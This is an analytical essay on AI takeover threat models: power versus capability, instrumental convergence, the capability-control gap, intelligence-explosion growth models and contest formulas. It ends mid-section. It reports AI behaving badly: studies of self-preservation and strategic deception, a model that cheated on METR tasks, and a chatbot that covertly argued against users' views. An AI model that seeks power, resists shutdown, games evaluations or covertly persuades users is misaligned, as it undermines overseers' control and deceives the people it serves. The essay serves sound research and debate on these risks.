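# Could advanced AI gain power over humans? How to model a growing capability gap

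## What it means for AI to gain power over humans

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over the main decisions about humanity's future against human wishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, traces the worry back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Some experts think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. People often assume, without noticing, that AI systems that are very good at tasks would also get their way when humans object, and much of the disagreement depends on this assumption.

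### Capability and power

Capability means how well a system or group performs tasks, given the resources it has. Relative power means one side's ability to get its way when another side resists. An adviser might understand tax law, logistics and the moods of voters better than anyone alive, but have no money, no staff and no access to any machine except her terminal. She is highly capable but has little power, since a ruler who dislikes her advice can ignore it. If the ruler gives her signing authority over the treasury, her power increases sharply even though her capability hasn't changed. Her power may also grow without any formal grant, because after ten years of advice that always proved right, the ruler may sign whatever she puts on the desk.

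Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the dependence as a function:

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

Here P is effective power, c cognitive capability, a autonomy, r access to resources, d delegated authority, k coordination with other systems and people, and η the surrounding institutions and controls. The adviser has a very high c and almost no r or d. The Sienickis don't specify the form of F, so nobody can use it to compute P, but it shows how much a forecast based on c alone leaves out.

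In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a case for optimism on this distinction. They accept that AI capability will probably keep rising indefinitely. They describe the worry as having two steps, in which capability leads to power and power leads to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to give up on preventing the first step and try to make very powerful systems benign. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step with ordinary engineering, by giving a system only the access its task requires, auditing and monitoring it, and fitting circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. They expect firms to do much of this unprompted, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

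Limiting an AI's access is difficult because access also makes the AI useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may face pressure to relax limits on access and permissions where those limits slow work down or cost money. Whether this pressure outweighs the pressure to keep the limits is an empirical question, and a model in which power rises automatically with capability assumes the answer.

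A contest is any episode in which AI systems and people, or people with different AI, pursue incompatible outcomes, whether by force, persuasion, competition or law. The capability gap is the difference in capability between AI systems and humans on the tasks that matter in a contest, so a lead in protein chemistry may be irrelevant in a lawsuit. The gap also depends on which humans are being compared with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who have AI to help them, and see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent. That view seems fair as long as the AI helping people really serves them.

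### Power to and power over

If AI systems acquire a great deal of power, humans may or may not lose power as a result. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) examines this question in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. He distinguishes "power to", the capacity to take a wide range of actions, from "power over", the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do.

The usual argument that AI will seek power is about "power to", meaning the ability to act. Money, computers and energy help with almost any project, so systems with many different goals would have a reason to acquire them. But a researcher who cures cancer gains this power by growing rich, and the people she cures gain some too. "Power over" others is different, at least when the holder has no legitimate claim to it, because one party's gain is then the other's loss. If we infer that AI will have "power over" us because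 it will gain "power to", we have changed the meaning of "power". Bales thinks one can repair the argument, but only by adding claims about the world.

He also separates three things humans might lose. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people can no longer build decent daily lives, with food, shelter and social ties. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. One of these can happen without the others. For example, humans might keep most of the Earth's resources and live well on them, but be largely disenfranchised because AI systems run the rest of the galaxy. The sense of disempowerment most useful for modelling is close to disenfranchisement, in that humans lose the ability to shape their collective future, whether or not anyone seized it.

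An AI system might seek control over people because it wants their labour for its own projects, or wants to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. This would be worthwhile only if people were still useful or dangerous to it. The system would have to be strong enough to dominate people, but not so strong that it had little reason to. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone and is unsure that it exists, although AI would presumably pass through it if capability grows gradually. Force would also have to work better than trade. Humans would retaliate with the help of any AI they still controlled, and nations often buy from one another what they could try to take.

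AI systems whose goals have nothing to do with people could also disempower them by using up land, energy and materials that people need. This requires goals of very broad scope, or a very large number of systems with modest goals, but it doesn't require a Goldilocks zone. A trading system with the goal of making as much money as possible, with no limit of time or method, could always use more resources, unlike a system with the goal of judging one trade within the next minute.

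Bales ends with ten claims that bear on whether radical disempowerment will happen, including that some systems will have broad goals, that humans will fail to control those goals, that people will voluntarily give such systems substantial power, and that force will work better than cooperation. The full set is neither necessary nor sufficient for radical disempowerment. He finds the case relatively strong under the most extreme assumptions, but considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative and the matter unsettled. He wrote before AI agents came into wide use, and the claims that some systems will pursue goals and that people will give them real authority now look less speculative than the others.

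The outcome also depends heavily on whether any system or group gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A single contest could then decide who holds power. In a multipolar world, where several systems or groups compete and none can dominate, humans might ally with some AI systems against others.

Humans can also lose power without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that sufficient disruption alone could cause humans to lose control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their oversight stops working. A model in which human and AI shares of power always add up to one cannot represent either of these cases or the cancer cure.

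### Why an AI might seek resources and continued operation

Here, an AI "wants" an outcome if its behaviour steers toward it, and the arguments do not depend on feelings or malice. A machine tasked with fetching coffee cannot do so if it is switched off. Staying on is therefore useful for almost any goal, as are money, information and computing hardware. Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means.

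In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes the idea precise by assuming an agent that maximises expected utility and an observer who knows nothing about which outcomes the agent prefers. A simple case shows why such an agent would tend to keep its options open. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and one path keeps three of them open while another leads straight to the fourth. To the observer, each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the agent has a three-in-four chance of taking the path with more options. Being switched off is like the path with a single outcome.

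Tarsney also proves that some positions can't be ranked by power, which limits this reasoning. Suppose again that there are four possible outcomes. On path A, the agent rules out any one outcome, and the other three become equally likely. On path B, it raises the probability of one outcome of its choice to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that wants only to avoid one disaster (utility 0 for the disaster, 1 for everything else) has an expected utility of 1 on A and 5/6 on B. An agent that values only one outcome has an expected utility of 1/3 on A and 1/2 on B. We therefore can't predict which path an agent will take without knowing its goals. The prediction that an agent will seek power is firmer when near-absolute power is within reach, because being able to bring about almost any outcome serves almost any goal. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may help us predict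 relatively little in a crowded world where seeking power requires sacrifices and carries risk.

Thorstad (2026) raises a sharper objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Even if power would help an agent, it does not follow that the agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument from the usefulness of power to catastrophe must also show that AI systems will care so little about such things that they would disempower humanity to achieve their goals.

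This makes the degree of alignment important. Alignment loosely means that AI systems pursue what we want them to pursue, but the models represent it as a number from 0 to 1, α, which is the weight an AI's goals give to human welfare. Thorstad points out that a system which slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is strictly speaking misaligned, but its α would be close to 1 and it would threaten no one. He doubts that training errors will grow into drastic misalignment, and reports that when he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sound moral reasons. This shows that the model can state the objection, but it is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do with tools, time and something to gain. Thorstad is right, though, that the standard examples of AI systems pursuing unintended goals, such as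 a game-playing agent that hoarded keys and ignored the chests they opened, mostly come from very simple systems.

Experiments on more capable models have not settled the question either. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including self-preservation, strategic deception and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on this evidence, a rating that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. Test conditions were often artificial, and the studies cover only models available up to mid-2025, which are much less capable than those of late 2026. Uuk and colleagues also distinguish alignment from control, because people might still control a misaligned system if their safeguards were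 good enough.

### The capability-control gap

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a compact way to express the fear that safeguards will fall behind:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) is the consequential capabilities of AI at time t. C_control(t) is the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, monitor, restrain and interrupt what AI does. G differs from the capability gap between AI and humans, because people might fall far behind AI systems at nearly every task and still have reliable means of stopping them.

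The Sienickis present G as conceptual shorthand, because its two terms share no unit. One might measure capability by the length of the tasks a system can complete, and control by the share of harmful actions that monitors catch, but a percentage cannot be subtracted from a number of hours. Converting both to scores between 0 and 1 does not help, because whether G rises or falls can then depend on how an analyst weights the evidence. Suppose one analyst scores capability as rising from 0.40 to 0.60 and control as rising from 0.50 to 0.65, so G rises by 0.05. A second analyst, assessing the same evidence, agrees on capability but gives more weight to the improvements in monitoring and scores control as rising from 0.50 to 0.75, so G falls by 0.05.

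Even on a sound common scale, a widening gap would not prove danger, because safeguards may start with a wide margin, as when a system can read a database but cannot change it. Safeguards may also have been inadequate from the start, even if the gap stays constant or shrinks. Drawing a conclusion would require a threshold above which specified safeguards fail against specified behaviour, and the Sienickis do not establish one. A single total can also mislead, since better monitoring of one channel raises C_control even if another channel remains unguarded.

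Timing is easier to observe. If developers change their systems faster than anyone can assess the changes and respond, some systems will be in use before their safeguards are ready, unless existing restrictions cover the changes or someone delays deployment.

### What any model has to assume

A model of relative power needs a quantity that can be calculated, usually either a share of resources or w, the probability that the AI side wins an open contest. To derive either one from rising capability, the modeller has to specify six things.

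1. The growth path. Capability may rise steadily, in jumps, or toward a ceiling, and people's own capability may rise with the AI they control. A gradual path gives people more warning, and also makes it likelier that AI spends time in the Goldilocks zone.

2. The conversion of capability into power. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor restate their view that a long causal chain separates gains in capability from effects on society. A modeller who agrees will let w respond slowly to capability. One who expects people to hand over access freely will make it respond fast.

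3. Each side's aims. For AI this means α and the scope of its goals. Human aims matter as well, since people who would rather shut AI down than share anything with it give it a different set of incentives from people willing to trade.

4. Who counts as a side. "Humans against AI" is itself an assumption. States and companies have rival interests and AI of their own, and AI systems may compete with one another.

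5. What humans can withhold. The models use independence, θ, for the fraction of its full output that AI could produce without human cooperation. At θ = 0.2, a complete human refusal to cooperate would cost AI four fifths of its output. At θ = 1 it would cost nothing, and that source of leverage would be gone.

6. Whether a loss can be reversed. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only when humanity has lost both its meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of restoring it. People could meet that description while remaining alive and prosperous. If they keep some way back, such as the ability to replace the systems they rely on, losing one contest need not decide the next.

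## How fast the capability gap could widen

AI systems have become more capable mainly because developers give them more computing power and better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of both. The computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance each year to roughly a third of what it was the year before. The two gains multiply, so effective compute, which combines them, has grown more than tenfold a year.

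Developers can also run more copies. Once they have trained a system, the number they can run depends only on how many chips they have and how much computing each copy uses. Doubling the number of chips, or using software that needs half as much computing, will double the AI workforce almost at once.

Human capability has also grown through a feedback loop. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cites the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the last million years population grew faster when there were more people. Presumably, more people had more ideas, and the better technology that resulted could support more people. But a human generation takes decades, and nobody can copy a trained engineer. Without AI, people become more capable through schooling, tools and better organisation, all of which change slowly. A model that covers five or ten years can therefore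 treat unaided human capability as roughly constant. Whether the gap widens as fast as AI improves then depends on how much of the new AI works for the people it is compared with.

### The feedback loop

People worry most that AI systems will take over AI research. Better AI would do faster research, which would produce still better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

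A simple model shows what this would take. Let R be cumulative research, meaning all the research effort that has ever gone into AI software, and let S be software quality, meaning how much useful work the software gets out of each chip. Suppose that

S = R^r

so that S doubles r times whenever R doubles once. Suppose also that AI does all the research and that the number of chips is fixed, so the pace of research is proportional to S. After R has doubled, doubling it again takes twice as much new research, but the AI now works 2^r times as fast. The next doubling therefore takes 2/2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long as the last. At r = 1.2 that is about 0.87 times as long, and growth accelerates. At r = 0.8 it is about 1.15 times as long, and growth slows. If the first doubling takes a year, the model gives these figures:

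| r | 1st doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 21 months | 42 months | 20 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 7 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

In the accelerating case (r = 1.2), growth speeds up only slightly at first. Cumulative research doubles in the first year, grows by a factor of about 2.2 in the second, and by a factor of about 76 in the seventh.

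Growth can accelerate even if ideas are becoming harder to find. At r = 1.2, each doubling of software quality takes more research than the one before, but the AI workforce grows fast enough that it takes less time. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) takes 1.2 as its central estimate from earlier work on how much AI software improves when research effort doubles. The range around that estimate is 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of the range, each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, and at the top it takes about a sixth as long, so it is unclear from the evidence whether the loop would speed up.

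Ord points out that models like this one describe gains in efficiency rather than intelligence, with the same chips doing ever more work of a given quality. He regards them as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also use their research to make their successors more intelligent.

### Chips, experiments and energy

The simple model assumes that research needs only AI labour, but in practice researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that nine-tenths of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and the rest into final training runs. If a laboratory had a thousand times as many AI researchers but the same chips, most of those researchers might be waiting for results.

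AI may also improve some parts of the process much more than others. Suppose training a model involves two steps, each using one unit of computing, and AI can improve only the second. If AI cuts the computing needed for the second step by a factor of ten, the total falls from 2 units to 1.1. Even a thousandfold cut leaves the total just over 1, so overall efficiency has not quite doubled. Progress accelerates for a while, then stalls until AI learns to improve the other step, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

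Software quality may have a ceiling too. Ord models one by multiplying the growth rate by (1 − A/K), where A is capability and K is its maximum. Growth then slows with very little warning: the rate is still 90% of what it would be without a ceiling when capability is a tenth of the maximum, and 50% when it is half. If the ceiling is a million times today's level, growth will look unlimited for almost the whole rise. Other limits, such as the power, capital and data that Cunningham and colleagues mention, could slow growth much earlier.

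AI could loosen some of these limits by helping make more and better chips. Davidson and colleagues describe three loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and training methods. In the chip technology loop, AI does the design and research work of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build the factories, run them and mine the materials. The figures below are their rough estimates, and the odds are for each loop working alone.

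| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | About 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Many months to fit out factories and print chips | 65% | About 10^6 |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | About 10^5 using energy captured on Earth |

A thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently produced about one jump in capability as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The software loop has room for about four such jumps. The chip production loop is the most likely to accelerate, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, but it is the slowest to start. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 90% when all three loops run together.

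These odds don't account for regulation, conflict or any decision to slow down, so the real odds are lower. Companies could decide to slow down. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for them to do so voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

### How long each cycle takes

In the simple model with r = 1.2, the first ten doublings take 5.8 years, and the infinitely many remaining doublings all fit into the next two years. Economists treat this result as a sign of very fast growth until the equation stops applying. Nobody working on these models seems to think capability will really become infinite.

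Ord argues that the equation goes wrong earlier than this, because it treats improvement as continuous when real improvement comes in steps. A developer trains a model, the model helps to design the next one, and the developer trains that. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. If every generation takes three months, there are only four in a year, and four finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one.

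He proves that capability can become infinite by some date only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and the gains must add up without limit. For example, suppose AI researchers run on chips whose speed they keep doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Even small gains would suffice if the generations shortened like this. But if every generation takes at least a day, capability can't become infinite by any date, however large the gain per generation.

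Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely, since designing, training and testing a model will always take some time. He sketches a plausible scenario in which progress starts at today's exponential rate, then speeds up as AI takes over more of the work and generations shorten. Once generations can't shorten any further, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and eventually levels off.

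This makes the most extreme outcomes less likely, but the gap could still widen quickly. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, each year would bring what used to be a decade of AI progress.

### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the stronger claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that the claim rests on insufficiently supported assumptions about growth, and that its leading philosophical defences don't provide the missing support.

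The history of technology partly supports his doubts. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. The usual reply is that AI differs from a product like wheat because better AI adds to the AI research workforce. That is a good reason to treat AI as a special case, but it doesn't show that the extra workforce will be large enough.

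A related doubt is that huge increases in computing power seem to produce only modest gains in performance. The Elo ratings of chess programs, for example, have risen roughly in a straight line. Ord replies that Elo ratings are logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one, so a straight line on a chart is weak evidence for either side.

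Cunningham and colleagues try to measure today's loop. In the simple model AI does all the research, so software that is 1% better produces 1% more research effort. Today people and experiments supply much of the effort, so the same improvement produces less. If a 1% improvement produces s% more effort, the loop can sustain its own acceleration only when r × s is above 1. They take r to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research 15% more productive. Their rough estimate is 9%, which makes s about 0.6.

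The loop would then be too weak today, though it appears to be getting stronger. The result is also sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that number in their formula raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the loop would already exceed. This isn't a fair test either, because research inputs may have grown faster as well. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

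The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he refers to the same model but concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same. By contrast, Cunningham and one of his co-authors, Parker Whitfill, say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, they write that they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can settle the matter, because a weak loop may later strengthen and a strong one may weaken.

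AI researchers were similarly divided. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked them about the argument that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was a 41–60% chance that the argument was broadly correct, and this had hardly changed since 2016.

The dispute may matter less for the balance of power than it seems, because the capability gap could widen faster than institutions can adapt even if Thorstad is right about the singularity. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, a century of technological progress could fit into a decade, even without a software feedback loop.

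### How much research AI already does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, gives the most direct measurement so far. In October, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

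The tasks that people still have to do limit how much AI can speed up the work as a whole. Suppose that all tasks are equally long, that agents do their share instantly, and that people do the rest at their old pace. If agents do 23% of the tasks, the work goes at most 1.3 times as fast as before. Doubling their share to 46% raises the limit to 1.9 times, and doubling it again to 92% raises it to more than twelve times. Steady progress in automation can therefore produce little acceleration for years and then a lot. Progress could also stall at 80% if the last fifth of the work calls for judgement that AI lacks.

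According to OpenAI's September figures, reported in eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had more computing power, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents. OpenAI has not shown that more hours of agent work produce proportionally more science.

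METR uses a different measure, the time horizon. Its researchers time human experts on a set of software tasks, then estimate the length of task at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours, though the agent itself usually takes much less time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fitted the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date.

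The best models have since become too capable for the test to measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the test's 228 tasks take a person that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, METR could not give a firm figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if the evaluators left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. These measurements are too uncertain to show whether progress has accelerated since then.

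Ord's deeper worry about time horizons is that a system that never failed at this kind of task would have an infinite horizon but might still learn slowly or lack originality. METR stresses that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that performance drops when people judge the results as a whole.

### From measurements to forecasts

Forecasters expect broader abilities to arrive much later than one might infer from the research figures. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong prediction records) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

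These dates are consistent with OpenAI's figures. A system could do most AI research long before it could match a good barrister, diplomat and head teacher, and the milestone requires matching all of them. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the rest of the economy. Progress may be fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and much of mathematics. If so, narrow capabilities could improve at an accelerating rate while broad ones kept improving at their old pace.

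A single date for "human-level AI" is also a poor guide to when the balance of power might shift. AI could gain an advantage in a cyberattack or a financial market while it was still worse than people at many jobs. Explosive progress confined to narrow tasks might also leave AI no better at persuading people or forecasting events, skills that could matter more in a particular contest.

### Smooth, accelerating and sudden growth

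Three kinds of path are worth modelling separately.

On a smooth path, AI capability grows at a roughly constant or falling percentage rate. The feedback model produces this path when r is 1 or less. The gap may still become enormous, but each year's change resembles the last, and people can learn from the problems of one generation of AI before they face the next.

On an accelerating path, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Davidson and colleagues' gradual scenario eventually follows such a path. Its software and chip technology loops are too weak to accelerate by themselves, so rapid growth begins only once AI and robots expand chip production. Capability grows at about the 2020 to 2024 pace at first, and by the end it doubles in months or less. The early years would be hard to distinguish from a smooth path, because the table's figures for r = 1.0 and r = 1.2 differ by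 less than the error in any current measurement.

On a sudden path, most of the change happens before people can respond. In Davidson and colleagues' rapid scenario, software improvements alone multiply effective compute by a million or more within months, and the improved technology then speeds up the chip loops. In their bumpy scenario, software raises effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows, after which further growth depends on chips. They consider a takeoff lasting only minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because training a new model takes months and computing power is limited. A sudden takeoff would therefore take months, which is still less time than most legislatures take to pass a law.

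How the capability gap grows determines how much each side's prospects can change between decisions. If the gap grows smoothly, the AI side's chance of prevailing might rise by a few percentage points a year, and both sides could adjust their terms along the way. If the gap jumps, that chance could go from negligible to overwhelming within a single round of negotiation, and a bargain made before the jump is hard to keep afterwards.

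## From capability to power over a series of contests

Greater capability gives AI more power only if it helps AI win contests. Researchers have compared AI with highly skilled people in several fields, including persuasion and forecasting, which would matter in almost any struggle for influence.

### Persuasion and forecasting

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people recruited online rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about an unrelated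 subject, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, professional canvassers by 6.9, and AI by about 13.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking with a canvasser, even though the canvassers' firm had collected for that charity for years.

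AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that language models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

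Outside such experiments, few people sit down for a long political argument with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in ordinary use. They gave people four weeks to get used to a chatbot they had built, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income when the subject fitted the conversation. This moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points in another group that had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

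The covert chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten of its users never encountered it. This rarity explains at most part of the difference, because users who did encounter the subject also changed their views much less than those who had the open conversation. A passing mention is weak persuasion, and a longer argument would be easier to notice. Even though the mentions were rare and brief, users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

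In forecasting, the human lead has almost disappeared. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the professionals' lead at 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026, which is a statistical tie. The lead had grown from 9 points to 20 between late 2024 and mid-2025, so extrapolating from those figures would have wrongly predicted that it would keep growing. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a different set of questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in an open Metaculus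 contest that August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

### What the tests leave out

AI and people didn't actively oppose each other in either field. Each participant in the persuasion experiments heard from one persuader, with nobody arguing the other side, and the forecasters couldn't change the events they were forecasting. The tests measure skill under equal conditions, which are rare in real contests.

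Resources are the most obvious difference. If canvassers could reach four donors for every one that AI reached, then at the rates in the donation experiment they would raise about 26 pence for every 21 that AI raised, despite being a third as effective per conversation. AI could also have the greater reach, because one system can hold thousands of conversations at once. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages usually differ far more in how often people see them than in how persuasive they are, and that platforms can restrict who sends them.

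Legal authority and physical reach matter too. A court can freeze a bank account no matter how well the account holder argues, and an AI that correctly forecasts a power cut may have no way to cause or prevent one. People hold most of these advantages today but can delegate them.

Opponents also adapt. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters then made about 50% more claims per conversation. Their deficit against the AI in the same experiment fell from 6.0 points to 4.1, but their own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Slowing the AI down helped people much more than training them did. This suggests that a losing side may do better by changing the conditions of a contest than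 by trying to match its opponent, if it still has the authority to change them.

### The contest success function

Economists who study conflict often use a simple formula for the chance of winning:

w = A^m / (A^m + H^m)

Here w is the probability that the AI side prevails. A and H are the effective strengths of the AI side and the human side, meaning skill combined with resources, authority and reach. The exponent m sets how strongly the outcome depends on relative strength. If the AI side is twice as strong as the human side, it wins 67% of the time at m = 1 and 89% of the time at m = 3. As m approaches zero, each side's chance of winning approaches 50%. As m grows without limit, the stronger side's chance approaches 100%. Hirshleifer (1989) notes in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that the classic Lanchester equations of military combat assume this second limit.

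The case m = 1 can describe a contest won by whoever produces the best single attempt. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to solve a problem and AI systems make 200 of the same average quality. Each of the 1,200 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so AI wins one time in six, as the formula gives for A/H = 0.2. Jia and Skaperdas (2011) describe a similar derivation in *Technologies of Conflict*. Contests become more decisive when they add up many small trials. A player who wins 60% of single games would win about 98% of best-of-101 matches.

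The Elo rating system is a special case. It predicts a player's share of the points from the difference D between two ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If we define each player's strength as 10^(rating/400), the ratio of strengths is 10^(D/400), and the contest formula with m = 1 becomes the Elo formula. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Because chess players split the point when they draw, Elo predicts an average score rather than the chance of winning.

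Only the ratio of strengths matters in this version of the formula. If both sides double their strength, nothing changes, and a side that commits nothing is certain to lose. Hirshleifer thought this suited an open battlefield with full information. Where there are refuges, confusion and tired victors, he preferred a version based on the difference in strength:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(k(H − A)))

The constant k plays the role of m. In one of his examples, a side that doesn't fight still keeps about 7% of the prize. The choice of formula also affects what happens when everyone's capability grows. With k = 0.02, AI at strength 100 against people at 50 wins 73% of the time. If both sides double, it wins 88%. The ratio version with m = 1 gives 67% in both cases. So if a modeller expects people to keep pace in proportion, with the help of their own AI, people's chances hold steady under the ratio formula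 but worsen under the difference formula.

One can also give the defender an advantage by multiplying H by a constant. If that constant is 2 and m = 1, an attacker as capable as the defender wins only a third of the time.

Nobody has estimated m for a conflict between AI and people, and human wars provide little evidence. Jia and Skaperdas review a study of battles since 1600 in which leadership, morale and intelligence strongly predicted an attacker's success, while technology had no detectable effect once the study allowed for the other factors. Military historians had scored these qualities knowing who had won, which may have biased their scores. Strength also usually has to be inferred from results. Chess ratings predict games well because players have already played thousands of them. For a kind of contest that has never taken place, the ratio of strengths has to be assumed, and the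 formula can only be used to work out what follows from that assumption.

### Chess without a rook

Chess provides unusually clean evidence of how far skill can make up for fewer resources. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that easily beats the best human players from an equal start, also plays games in which it starts without some of its pieces.

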